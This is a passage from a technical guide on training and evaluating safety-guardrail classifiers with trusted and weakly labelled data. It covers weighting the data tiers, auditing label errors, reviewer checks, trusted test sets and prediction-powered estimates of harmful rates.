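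2√*d* × √(α²/*n*_T + (1 − α)²/*n*_W) + 2(1 − α)*A*

Here *n*_T and *n*_W are the numbers of trusted and weak records, and *d* measures how flexible the classifier is. *A* measures the mismatch between the tiers by adding how different their texts are to how many errors the best single classifier would make on the two sets of labels together. The formula's first term is the random error and its second is the systematic error.

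### When the best weight is zero

Suppose a developer who trains only on trusted records moves a small share *s* of the weight to the weak tier. The first term falls by about 2*s*√(*d*/*n*_T), and the second rises by 2*sA*. The move helps only if √(*d*/*n*_T) is greater than *A*, which means *n*_T must be less than *d*/*A*². With more trusted records than that, the best weight on the weak tier is zero, however many weak records there are.

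In the paper's illustration, *d* is 1,601 and *A* is 0.715, so the threshold is about 3,130 target records. The best weight changes quickly near the threshold. With 100,000 source records, the formula gives the target data 8% of the total weight when there are 1,000 target records, 64% when there are 3,000, and 100% when there are about 3,130 or more.

Ben-David and colleagues add that a very small amount of source data is also best ignored, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) repeats this claim. Their formula doesn't quite support it, because below the threshold the source data always gets some weight, although only 0.4% with 1,000 target records and 10 source records.

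This α minimises an upper limit on the error rather than the error itself, so it can differ from the best weight. In the worked example, the best weight on the weak labels gets small but never reaches zero, because a small weight multiplies the bias by a small number and squaring makes the result smaller still. The mismatch *A* also counts every wrong label, including random flips. As the previous section showed, random flips slow learning but don't change which classifier is best, so the formula can lead a developer to discard weak data that would have helped.

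The general pattern held in an experiment where Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive from negative product reviews, with clothing as the target and books, DVDs, electronics or kitchenware as the source. The α that minimised an approximation of the limit also gave low error on test reviews. The more clothing reviews there were, the higher α needed to be, and with enough of them, training on clothing reviews alone worked best. The limit was useless for predicting the actual error rate, because the mismatch term alone was above one half for books and DVDs.

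A newer result is closer to the worked example. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, studied a class of problems in which the source's decision boundary may be tilted relative to the target's. They proved that the error of the best possible method shrinks in proportion to

1 / (*n*_T + *s*² / (1/*n*_W + τ²))

where *s* is how strongly the source's labels point in the right direction and τ is the size of the tilt. The second part of the denominator is what the source adds to the target sample. It is never negative, but it can't exceed *s*²/τ², even with unlimited source data. With *s* = 1 and τ² = 0.01, that cap is 100, the same as in the worked example. More weak records tell the developer more about the weak source, but not how the source relates to the truth.

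### One weight for many kinds of text

The objective has a single α for the whole dataset, but weak labels are usually good for some kinds of text and bad for others. Chen and Feng describe training on a mixture as a vote held separately for each kind of text. Each tier's vote depends on its total weight, how common that kind of text is in the tier, and how lopsided its labels are.

Take the earlier example in which a labelling model marks 900 of 1,000 harmful slang requests safe, in what is now a weak tier of 100,000 records. Suppose a trusted tier of 1,000 records has 10 such requests, all correctly marked harmful. The slang makes up 1% of each tier, so "safe" wins the vote if

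0.9(1 − α) > α + 0.1(1 − α)

which happens when the weak tier's weight, 1 − α, is above about 56%. Pooling gives it 99%. If the slang made up 3% of the weak tier, the limit would fall to about 29%, because the same mistake would have more votes.

Lowering the weak tier's weight to protect the slang requests also reduces its influence on other topics, including those where its labels are right and trusted records are scarce. If the trusted tier had no slang requests, the vote on them would use only weak labels. The vote is a simplification, because real classifiers generalise from one kind of text to another, but it explains how adding weak data can improve an average score and still make results much worse in one category.

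### How many trusted labels make weak ones unnecessary

In theory, weak data stops being useful at some point, but the theory doesn't specify that point for real text. The best-known attempt to find it is *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023). (Dawei Zhu also led the BERT experiments in the previous section.) The team noticed that methods for learning from weak labels were tuned on hundreds or thousands of correctly labelled validation examples, and asked what would happen if the developer trained on those examples instead.

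Zhu and colleagues compared five weak-supervision methods on eight English datasets, none of them about safety, using RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT. On most datasets, fine-tuning on the clean examples alone beat the weak-supervision methods once there were more than about 10 clean examples per class. On the hardest dataset for direct fine-tuning, which involved finding names in text, it needed 400 clean sentences, still only 0.3% of the number of weakly labelled ones. When the researchers removed the clean validation examples, none of the weak-supervision methods did noticeably better than the weak labels used to train them.

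The study found some value in weak labels. Training on them first and then on the clean labels matched or beat the elaborate methods, even with five clean examples per class. But the advantage of this simple method over using only clean examples shrank as the number of clean examples grew. With 50 per class, or 500 sentences for the name-finding tasks, the advantage was below 1% on six of the eight datasets.

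Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that these datasets were too easy. They reproduced the earlier finding on the old datasets, where clean labels alone caught up after fewer than 200 examples on four of the six. They then built BoxWRENCH, a benchmark with more classes, less balanced data and more specialised subjects. On two of its datasets, one of bank customers' questions and one of product reviews, clean labels alone caught up only after more than 1,000 examples.

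Some of this disagreement comes from how the two papers count examples. The bank dataset has 77 classes, so 1,000 examples is only about 13 per class. The product dataset has 31 classes, which makes it about 32 per class. Neither number is very far from those in *Weaker Than You Think*. BoxWRENCH's legal dataset, Claude9 (unrelated to the AI model), is a stronger counterexample and more like guardrail data. The task is to find unfair sentences in online terms of service, and over 90% of the sentences belong to one class. The table compares training on clean labels alone with training on weak labels first, using F1 for Claude9 and accuracy for the others.

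| Dataset | Clean labels | Clean only | Weak first, then clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude9 (unfair contract terms) | 50 | 16.5 | 34.5 |
| | 200 | 34.7 | 58.2 |
| ChemProt (chemicals and proteins) | 100 | 50.4 | 62.5 |
| | 1,607 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| MASSIVE18 (requests to voice assistants) | 127 | 75.3 | 81.1 |
| | 2,033 | 89.8 | 89.9 |

On Claude9, adding weak labels still improved the score by over 23 points when all the clean labels were in use. The paper's text puts this gap at only 5%, which doesn't match its table. Unfair sentences are rare in this dataset, so a random sample of 200 labeled sentences contains only a handful of each kind, and a law student's keyword rules can find many more. Training data for a guardrail has the same problem with rare categories of harm.

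The accuracy of the weak labels also matters. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the labeling rules for ChemProt with help from a neuroscience PhD student, which raised label accuracy from 55% to 63%. A model trained only on clean labels then needed about 1,600 examples, instead of 800, to catch up on F1.

In both papers, the weak labels mostly came from keyword rules and similar programs. Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, used AI models to label three sets of medical images. They pooled the weak labels with different numbers of expert ones. The weak labels stopped helping at about 100 expert labels for slides of tissue, between 20 and 50 for photographs of skin, and between 250 and 500 for chest X-rays. Beyond those points they did real damage, lowering AUC by as much as 0.10 on the slides, 0.23 on the skin photographs and 0.08 on the X-rays. (The figure for the skin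 photographs comes from the worse of two labelling models. With the other, the largest loss was 0.14.)

A larger classifier didn't help much. When weak labels dominated training, six image classifiers all reached an AUC between 0.84 and 0.87 on the slides, though the largest had 11 times as many parameters as the smallest. The labelling model seems to have limited their performance. On the slides and the skin photographs, its mistakes did more harm than the same number of random label flips, by 0.08 to 0.20. On the chest X-rays they did slightly less harm than random flips, because a label that confuses two diseases still marks the image as abnormal.

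Xu and colleagues propose training on the expert labels alone first, and adding the weak labels only if the resulting model scores below the weak labeller on validation data. This rule was right in 39 of 42 comparisons, including all 30 in which the difference was statistically significant. In the worked example, the rule works for pooling because pooling stops helping at about 100 trusted labels, the point at which the trusted and weak estimates are equally accurate. Giving the weak estimate a small weight still helps after that, so the rule is too strict for a developer who can weight the tiers or train on them in sequence.

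### What more labels buy

Whether a developer needs a weak tier also depends on how much more data of any kind would help. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured this for probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They trained probes on 20 models, using between 32 and a million labels. They defined error as 1 minus the AUC, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 0.

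The error falls towards a floor that depends on the size of the language model. For a model with *N* billion parameters and *D* labels, the law is

*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + (0.5 − *E*(*N*)) × *B* / (*B* + *D*√*N*)

where *E*(*N*) is the floor and *B* is a constant. The fraction at the end is the share of the distance from guessing to the floor that the probe has yet to cover. It equals one half when *D* = *B*/√*N*, so quadrupling the size of the model halves the number of labels needed to get halfway.

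For the main task, judging whether a short factual statement is true, the floor for the Qwen2.5 family of models is 0.15 × *N*^−0.22 and *B* is 3,400. Fitting each model separately is more accurate. By that method, the probe covered half the distance after about 8,200 labels on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and about 240 on the 72-billion-parameter one. The separate fits give these approximate errors:

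| Labels | Probe on the 0.5B model | Probe on the 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Floor | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Going from 10,000 labels to 100,000 lowers the error by 0.12 on the small model and by 0.01 on the large one. If the extra 90,000 labels are weak, even a slight systematic error in them could cancel the large model's gain. A weak tier therefore probably helps a small classifier more than one built on a large model. This is an inference, because Wu and Wei didn't vary label accuracy, and their labels for this task are correct by construction.

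These numbers won't apply to other projects, because *B* ranged from 400 to 3,400 between model families and has to be fitted again for each task. Wu and Wei also deliberately made their datasets hard, using pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. On several publicly available safety datasets, a probe was close to its best score after 32 labels. Of their six tasks, judging whether content breaks a given policy clause is the most like a guardrail's work, but it followed the size law least closely. They suggest this may be because its labels mix human votes, listed categories and language models' judgments.

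A guardrail that is a fine-tuned language model may also behave differently from a probe. But the method is useful for planning, because a developer can train on 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 trusted records and see whether the error is still falling.

### Ways to mix the tiers

**Pooling** puts all the records in one training set. It is the easiest method but also the most exposed to the weak tier's mistakes, because that tier is larger and gets nearly all the weight. It is reasonable when trusted records are very scarce or the weak labels are nearly as good as the trusted ones.

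**Weighting** keeps one training run but makes trusted records count for more. The developer can try several values of α and choose among them on trusted validation records. For a particular kind of classifier and target, Chen and Feng proved that a similar check on target data guarantees results almost as good as ignoring the source, even if the source is useless. With high weights, the classifier may start to memorise the trusted records. If half of every batch comes from 1,000 trusted records and half from 100,000 weak ones, the classifier trains on each trusted record 100 times during one pass through the weak tier.

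**Weak first, trusted last** means training on the weak tier and then continuing on the trusted one. The classifier learns general patterns from the large weak tier, and the trusted records have the final influence on it. Zhu and colleagues compared this method with pooling the tiers and with half-and-half batches, and it performed best in most cases, sometimes by a large margin. It is the best default on current evidence, although that evidence comes from fairly small models and none of it from guardrails.

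How much the last stage can correct depends on which records are in the trusted tier. Zhu and colleagues varied how often the clean labels agreed with the weak ones. Results were best at about 50% agreement and dropped substantially above 70%, because a clean label that matches the weak one corrects nothing. A developer should therefore send reviewers some records whose weak labels look doubtful, as well as the random sample needed for the trusted test set. If no trusted record contains the misread slang, the last stage can do little to correct the misreading. A long last stage could also make the classifier forget rare harms that appear only in the weak tier.

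**Separate output heads** let the tiers share most of the network. One output layer learns to predict the weak labels, another learns to predict the trusted labels, and only the trusted one is used in deployment. The shared layers can learn from the weak tier what slang and threats look like, while the trusted head learns which text counts as harmful. This suits weak labels made under a different policy, which contain useful information about the text even though their judgments of harm are wrong. However, the trusted head learns only from trusted records, so it needs more of them than a pooled classifier would. The experiments above didn't test this method, so the case for it here rests on reasoning.

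A developer can also filter the weak tier before using any of these methods. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small labelled set to train a model that predicts which weak labels are reliable, then trains only on those. On tests of knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, this matched and sometimes beat training on correct labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to decide when a weak label is needed, and uses the stronger model's own answer when it isn't. For guardrails, *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) recommends treating every initial label on synthetic data as weak and cleaning the data before use. A filter can detect only the kinds of error in its labelled set, so it has the same weakness as the last training stage.

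### Comparing results with and without the weak tier

The weak labeller's accuracy isn't enough to decide whether adding its data will help. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) studies simple linear classifiers, which can reproduce some of a labeller's errors and filter out others. In one example, the weak labellers have the same average squared error in two situations, but the model trained on their labels has an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other. The paper also constructs two situations that call for opposite decisions about which of two labellers to rely on, yet look identical without correct labels, however much unlabelled data is available. A small number of trusted labels is enough to tell them apart.

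The most direct use of those labels is an experiment that any team with a trusted test set can run. The team trains the classifier from the same base model twice, once on the trusted tier alone and once with the weak tier added, and repeats both with several random seeds because scores vary a little between runs. For each version, it sets the threshold on trusted validation data so that both flag the same share of harmless prompts. Otherwise, one version may seem to catch more harmful prompts only because it flags more prompts overall. The team then compares how many harmful prompts each version misses in every category.

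Reporting by category matters because the point at which weak labels become harmful can vary widely. On the chest X-rays, Xu and colleagues found that it ranged from 50 expert labels for one finding to over 5,000 for another. For the label "No Finding", the labelling model's AUC was 0.28, far worse than guessing. Its labels therefore trained the classifier towards the wrong answer, which an average over all 15 labels would have hidden.

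Small categories need some care with statistics. Both versions are tested on the same records, so only the records that one version gets right and the other gets wrong help to compare them. Suppose that in one category the weak tier causes 12 new misses and fixes 3 old ones. If the weak tier made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. But with 14 categories, there would be roughly a 40% chance of seeing such a result in at least one category by luck alone, so the team should repeat the test on fresh records before acting on it. A split of 8 to 5 would not be evidence of a real difference.

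If the weak data does harm results in a category, the team can remove that category's weak records, or have reviewers relabel a few hundred of them, and keep the rest of the weak tier. It should then rerun the comparison on every category, because records in one category also affect how the classifier treats similar texts in others.

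## Auditing tiers and keeping a trusted test set

To find out how many labels in a tier are wrong, a developer needs people to check some of them. How the developer picks the records determines what the check can show. In a *random audit*, every record has the same chance of selection, so the share of wrong labels in the sample estimates the share in the tier. In a *targeted search*, reviewers check the records that look most likely to be wrong. This finds more errors per hour than a random audit, but it can't measure the tier's error rate, because the skipped records may contain errors too.

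### What a random audit can show

Suppose reviewers check *n* = 1,000 random records from a tier and find 50 wrong labels, so the estimated error rate *p* is 5%. The usual 95% confidence interval is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 5% plus or minus 1.35 percentage points. The margin depends on how many records the reviewers check and hardly at all on the size of the tier. Halving the margin takes 4,000 checks.

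The formula doesn't work when an audit finds no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. Suppose reviewers check 300 random records labelled safe and find none of them harmful. If the true share of harmful records were *q*, the chance of 300 clean draws would be (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰, which is below 5% once *q* exceeds about 1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the limit after *n* clean draws is roughly 3/*n*.

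A 1% limit can still let through a large share of the harmful records, because they are rare. If 2% of the whole pool is harmful, a safe pile that is 1% harmful contains about half of all the harmful records. To show that a source misses at most a tenth of them, the developer must lower the limit to about 0.2%, which takes about 1,500 draws with no harmful records. A plan that tolerates one harmful record in the sample needs about 2,300 draws.

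Good sources will often fail such a test. A source that misses only a twentieth of the harmful records would leave an average of about 1.5 in a sample of 1,500, so its sample would be clean only 22% of the time. A developer who wants good sources to pass reliably needs a larger sample and a test that allows a few errors.

### Auditing by class, source and policy version

When 2% of the pool is harmful, a source that labels everything safe has an error rate of only 2%. By that measure, it scores better than a source that catches every harmful record but wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones. An audit therefore has to report errors separately for records labelled safe and records labelled harmful.

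Each label source needs its own sample for a similar reason. In this invented tier, a language model labelled 90,000 records and a keyword rule labelled 10,000. Reviewers check 400 random records from each source.

| Source | Share of tier | Errors found in 400 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 90% | 8 | 2% ± 1.4 points |
| Keyword rule | 10% | 80 | 20% ± 3.9 points |

The tier's error rate is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by their shares of the tier: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, with a margin of 1.3 points. Dividing 88 errors by 800 checks would give 11%, because the sample overrepresents the rule's records. An unstratified sample of 800 would measure the overall rate about equally well, but it would include only about 80 of the rule's records, so the margin for the rule would be almost 9 points.

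The developer should also sample each policy version separately, because an old label may be wrong under the current policy. If an audit mixes old and new records, a change of policy looks like careless annotation. With separate samples, the developer can see when to relabel old records instead of retraining annotators.

The number of samples grows quickly. Two classes, five sources and three policy versions make 30 groups, and checking 300 records in each means checking 9,000 in total. If two reviewers each spend a minute on every record, that takes 300 hours. A developer can merge small, similar groups and devote most of the review time to records where a missed error would do the most damage.

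### Confident learning as a targeted search

The best-known method for choosing suspicious records comes from Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*. It compares each label with the prediction of a classifier that never trained on that record:

1. Split the data into parts (four in the paper's experiments). Train on all but one part, predict the left-out part, and repeat until every record has a prediction.
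2. For each class, average the probability that the classifier gives that class on records with that label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. If a record's probability for some class reaches that class's threshold, count the record as probably belonging to it. If it reaches more than one threshold, use the class with the highest probability.
4. Send the records whose probable class differs from their label to reviewers.

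The thresholds are meant to handle rare classes. Suppose the harm threshold is 0.40, the classifier's average probability of harm for records labelled harmful, and the safe threshold is 0.95, its average probability of safety for records labelled safe. A record labelled safe with a 0.45 probability of harm passes the harm threshold and becomes a suspect, although its most likely class is safe. A record labelled harmful with a 0.10 probability of harm and a 0.90 probability of safety falls below both thresholds, so the method counts it as neither class.

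Confident learning also estimates the error rate. If 60,000 of 98,000 records labelled safe count as safe, 600 as harmful and the rest as neither, the method scales the 600 up to about 970 errors. But this estimate assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Like the loss-based filters described earlier, the search also misses consistent mistakes such as the mislabelled slang.

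In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten well-known test sets, then had five crowd workers check each one. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged errors. In ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, they confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images, or about 6%.

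The researchers then had experts check both flagged and unflagged images. Labels were wrong on 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the others. Since 89% of ImageNet was unflagged, errors there affected about 14% of the dataset and brought the overall error rate to around 20%, so the method had found less than a third of the errors. Many of the errors it missed were fairly mild. In over half of them, the given label was right but a second label also fitted.

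A simpler search may work better on text. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) fine-tuned a pretrained model and ranked held-out records by loss, putting the labels with the lowest predicted probability first. This worked better than earlier methods, and adding confident learning improved it little or not at all. They also found that human errors were harder to detect than artificial ones because the losses of human errors overlapped with those of correct labels.

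One audit can include both a random sample and a targeted review. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a manual review of 100 randomly chosen verdicts from a model judge, and recommends a second review of cases near the boundary that most affects the paper's results. Even if the first review found no errors, the judge's error rate could still be as high as 3%. The second review could fix important mistakes, but its error rate would apply only to borderline cases.

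### Errors measured in safety data

The widest search of safety data is *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which examined 11 datasets for training harmless language models. (This is Zhaowei Zhu, not the Dawei Zhu who led the BERT experiments.) Their tool, Docta, turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the most similar texts, and flags labels that differ from those of their neighbours. It flagged 6.16% of labels on average, from 2.2% for obscene comments to 15.1% for Anthropic's data on harmless answers.

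The paper's abstract calls these label errors, but people checked only a sample of them. The researchers also introduced some of them when they converted the original Anthropic labels. Those labels recorded which of two conversations was *less* harmful, and the researchers marked that one "harmless" even if both were harmful. When they kept the pairs together, the tool flagged only 5.4%.

Zhu and colleagues had reviewers check 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged records from Civil Comments, a large set of online comments labelled for toxicity. The reviewers found 415 errors among the flagged records and 189 among the unflagged ones, so the paper reports that the tool detects 415 of 604 errors, or 69%. But half the sample was flagged, compared with 4.8% of the full dataset. Weighted by their actual shares, flagged errors make up 0.048 × 41.5% ≈ 2% of the dataset and unflagged errors 0.952 ×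 18.9% ≈ 18%. By these reviewers' judgement, about 20% of the labels were wrong and the tool had found about a tenth of them.

A separate check of 200 randomly chosen comments found an error rate of 9%, plus or minus 4 points. The gap between 9% and 20% is hard to explain by chance, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards. In the smaller check, the human annotator read ChatGPT's answers and explanations before deciding.

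For *Protect*, the teacher model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed an even higher share of labels, 21%. Of 48,218 text labels, it changed 9,738 from "failed" to "passed" and only 341 from "passed" to "failed". The researchers attribute this to public datasets that had marked harmless text as a violation because of a keyword. They checked samples of the changes over several rounds, but they don't report how many of the changes were right.

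### When a changed label is a corrected one

The rate at which two sets of labels disagree can differ from the error rate of either set. If a task has two classes, and the original labels and a teacher model are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they will disagree on 18% of records, and each will be right on half of those. Replacing the original labels with the teacher's would then change 18% of the labels without making them more accurate.

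The Civil Comments reviewers confirmed only 415 of 1,000 suggested changes. If they were right, applying all 1,000 automatically would have fixed 415 labels and broken 585. This is hard to reconcile with the smaller check of 200 comments, in which the automatic changes raised label accuracy from 91.0% to 95.3%. The review covered many more changed labels, and the smaller check may have favoured changes that ChatGPT also supported.

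The effect of the changes on trained classifiers is also hard to judge, because the measured effect depends on which labels the test uses. These are BERT's results, given as F1 for Civil Comments and accuracy for BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, two sets of chatbot conversations.

| Dataset and test labels | Trained on original labels | Trained on changed labels |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, each model tested on its own version | 88.4 | 92.1 |
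| BeaverTails, only records with the same label in both | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| SafeRLHF, each model tested on its own version | 86.0 | 91.4 |
| SafeRLHF, only records with the same label in both | 90.2 | 91.3 |
| Civil Comments, each model tested on its own version | 69.8 | 73.5 |
| Civil Comments, sample checked by people | 47.3 | 53.9 |

On BeaverTails, the gain shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.4 when both models are tested on the same undisputed labels. Most of the 3.7 points therefore comes from an easier test, because labels that always agree with those of similar texts are easier to predict, whether or not they are right. The undisputed test isn't neutral either, since it leaves out every record the tool changed.

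The 6.6-point gain on the human-checked sample is better evidence that the changes helped. But about 90% of the suggested changes in the reviewed sample were from non-toxic to toxic, so training on them probably made the classifier flag more comments. Moving the original classifier's threshold might have raised F1 in the same way.

To find out whether a set of label changes is an improvement, a developer can have reviewers judge a random sample of the changed records without seeing the old or new label. The verdicts then show whether the new label is right, the old one is right, or the policy doesn't settle the matter. The developer also needs to sample unchanged records, because the old and new sources may share mistakes.

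### Checking the reviewers

Reviewers' mistakes matter most when label errors are rare. Suppose 2% of labels are wrong, and reviewers catch 90% of those but also reject 3% of the correct labels. They will report an error rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.03 × 98% ≈ 4.7%, and most of the labels they reject will be correct. A developer who knows both reviewer rates can estimate the true error rate as (4.7% − 3%)/(90% − 3%) ≈ 2%.

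Chong and colleagues found this kind of problem when they repeated part of the ten-dataset study. Some crowd workers had spent implausibly little time on each text and often disagreed with everyone else. With stricter conditions for workers, agreement on Amazon product reviews rose from a kappa of 0.01 to 0.56. The share of suspected errors that workers confirmed fell from 73% to 51%.

The counting rule made careless work look like evidence of bad labels. A label counted as wrong unless at least three of five workers chose it. If five workers click at random among four options, at least three will choose the correct label only about 10% of the time, so the rule would count about 90% of correct labels as errors.

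One standard way to limit reviewer error is a *blind second review*, in which another person judges the record without seeing the existing label or the first reviewer's answer. People who see a label tend to accept it if it is at all reasonable, as the 95% approval rate in the PolicyShiftGuard audit suggests.

*Known-answer items* are records with a settled label that the developer mixes into the review queue to measure how often each reviewer misses errors and rejects correct labels. They have to look like ordinary work, and a few aren't enough for a precise estimate. A reviewer who gets 45 of 50 right has an estimated accuracy of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 78% to 97%.

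*Adjudication* means that a senior reviewer or a panel settles disagreements. In the ImageNet review, at least two experts judged each image and agreed on 77% of them. All the experts then discussed the rest until they agreed. If two reviewers each make independent mistakes on 10% of records, they will disagree on 18% and be wrong together on 1%. Their shared mistakes never go to adjudication, which is a serious problem when the audit is supposed to show that fewer than 0.2% of records labelled safe are harmful. Every apparent miss in such an audit should be reviewed again, along with a sample of the records that both reviewers called safe.

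Expert time matters more for choosing a new label than for noticing that the old one is wrong. On the same flagged ImageNet images, crowd workers spent 5 seconds per image and experts spent 67, yet both groups found almost the same error rate (42% and 41%). But the workers more often accepted the algorithm's suggested replacement, including in cases where the experts decided that neither label fitted.

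### Why the test set must be trusted

A classifier scores higher on a weakly labelled test set when it repeats the labeller's mistakes. Suppose the earlier labelling model, which marks 90% of harmful slang requests safe, also labels a test set with 100 such requests. A classifier that marks all 100 safe will appear to be right on 90 of them, while one that flags them all as harmful will appear to be right on only 10.

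Chong and colleagues observed a similar effect in part-of-speech tagging, where a model labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. They replaced up to 20% of the labels in both the training and test data with real annotator mistakes. As they added more of the hardest kinds of mistakes, the score on the noisy test set rose while the score on correct labels fell. A developer with only the noisy test set would have concluded that the model was getting better.

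In an extreme case from a scientific library, reported by Vasquez (2026) in *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification*, a classifier that assigned detailed subject labels scored an F1 of about 0.54 against the library's routine labels and about 0.03 against independently verified ones. It still ranked subjects better than the lower score suggests, so some of the drop came from how it turned rankings into final labels. Safety labels have only a few classes, so they are unlikely to fail this badly.

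The results in *Protect* have the same weakness in a milder form. The number of relabelled texts equals the combined size of the training and test sets, so the teacher evidently relabelled the test set too. On toxic text, Protect's F1 was 82.7, compared with 68.7 for WildGuard, but only Protect had trained on the teacher's reading of the policy. The researchers left the teacher out of the comparison for this reason. GPT-4.1 scored 83.4 without such training, which suggests that the test labels are at least reasonable.

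Teams that use public benchmarks still need a trusted test set, because benchmark labels can be wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, compares guardrails on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets and scores them against the datasets' own labels. In the largest, ToxicChat, only about 7% of prompts are toxic, so a few wrong labels can distort the scores. If 350 of 5,000 prompts were toxic and 1% of each class had the wrong label, a perfect classifier would get an F1 of only 93.

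Correcting test labels can also change which model ranks highest. Among 34 models compared on the ImageNet images whose labels people had corrected, the model ranked first by the original labels fell to 29th, and the one ranked last rose to first. Over the whole test set, the ranking hardly changed. The reversal may also be partly an artefact, because the study used ResNet-50 to find the errors and propose the corrections, and the new leader was ResNet-18, a smaller model from the same family.

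### Building the test set and keeping it separate

A developer should draw the test records at random from the traffic the classifier will face, then have reviewers bring their labels up to the trusted standard. Drawing from already trusted records would favour easy cases, because reviewers agree on those. The set can include extra harmful records, and records with unsettled labels belong in a separate slice.

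The labelling process must not use these records. If someone includes them as examples in a labelling model's prompt, or uses them to improve a keyword rule, the weak labels will be unusually accurate on them. Error rates for label sources should come from a different trusted sample.

Tuning also needs its own trusted set. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a classifier on 400 harmful records, and each version really catches 80%. If the versions miss different records, the best will appear to catch about 84% by luck. The gap is smaller when they tend to miss the same records, but the best version's score is still too high on average. Developers should therefore use validation records to choose thresholds, training weights and the classifier version, and keep the test set for the final measurement.

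Correcting the test set can bias it. If reviewers recheck only the records on which the classifier disagrees with the label, every correction raises the classifier's score, while wrong labels that the classifier agrees with remain. Reviewers should also recheck a random sample, or the combined disagreements of several unrelated classifiers.

### Combining a trusted sample with machine labels

Trusted labels are expensive, but a developer can label live traffic by machine at low cost. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to use both without assuming that the machine is right. The developer takes the average of the machine labels on a large pool, and subtracts the machine's average error on a small trusted sample:

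estimate = (average machine label in the pool) − (average of machine label minus trusted label in the sample)

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of the conversations that a guardrail passed were actually harmful. A language model judge labels 100,000 of them and flags 6.0% as harmful. Reviewers check another 1,000 at random and find 40 harmful. The judge flagged 34 of those 40 and missed 6, but it also flagged 24 harmless ones. It therefore overcounted by 24 − 6 = 18 in 1,000, or 1.8 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 6.0% − 1.8% = 4.2%.

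The margin is 1.96√(*s*²/*n* + *t*²/*N*), where *s*² is the variance of the judge's errors in the trusted sample of size *n*, and *t*² is the variance of its labels in the pool of size *N*. With a pool this large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the first term.

| Method | Estimated share harmful | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels alone | 6.0% | ±0.15 points, but biased |
| Trusted labels alone | 4.0% | ±1.21 points |
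| Prediction-powered | 4.2% | ±1.08 points |
| Prediction-powered, with a weight | 4.1% | ±0.88 points |

The basic method adds little precision here, and it can reduce precision when harmful content is rarer. If only 1% of conversations were harmful and the judge were wrong on 5%, mostly through false alarms, the interval would be over twice as wide as with trusted labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by using the data to choose a weight for the machine labels, where 0 ignores them and 1 gives the basic method. In the original example, the best weight is about 0.57, which makes the interval as narrow as about 1,900 trusted labels would give alone, instead of the 1,000 actually used.

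*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing the size of the trusted sample in advance. For a margin of half a point in this example, the developer would need about 3,200 trusted labels with the judge and 5,900 without it. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to more quantities, including measures of how well a two-class classifier performs.

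The method requires the trusted sample and the pool to come from the same population, or a correction for the difference. Without that correction, reviewers can't check only the conversations users complained about. The judge also must not have learned from the trusted sample, or its errors there will look too small. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a simulation in which a tenth of the data had trusted labels and the predictor was trained on those same labels. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 58% of the time. Training on one part of the trusted sample and correcting on another, in rotation, removed most of the problem.

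Some developers need a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the harmful share is below 5%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into a cutoff for the share of content the judge flags. In the example, the judge catches 34 of 40 harmful conversations (85%) and wrongly flags 24 of 960 harmless ones (2.5%). If exactly 5% of conversations were harmful, the judge would flag 0.85 × 5% + 0.025 × 95% ≈ 6.6% of all conversations. The test lowers this to 5.7% to allow for uncertainty, mainly about the judge's two error rates. The judge flagged 6.0%, so the guardrail fails. If the developer knew those error rates exactly, the cutoff would be about 6.5% and the guardrail would pass.

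At the same 95% confidence, the weighted estimate from the same data has an upper limit of about 4.9%, so the guardrail would pass by that method. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that prediction-powered methods are often better at recognising a safe system, but argue that their own method gives the developer more information about the judge. The developer has to choose a method before seeing the results, because picking whichever one gives a pass would defeat the purpose of the test.

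Machine labels help least where the trusted sample is smallest. The 40 harmful conversations in the example average about three for each of the 14 categories of harm. That is too few to estimate how often the judge misses each kind of harm, no matter how many more conversations it labels.

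## Rules for promotion and demotion

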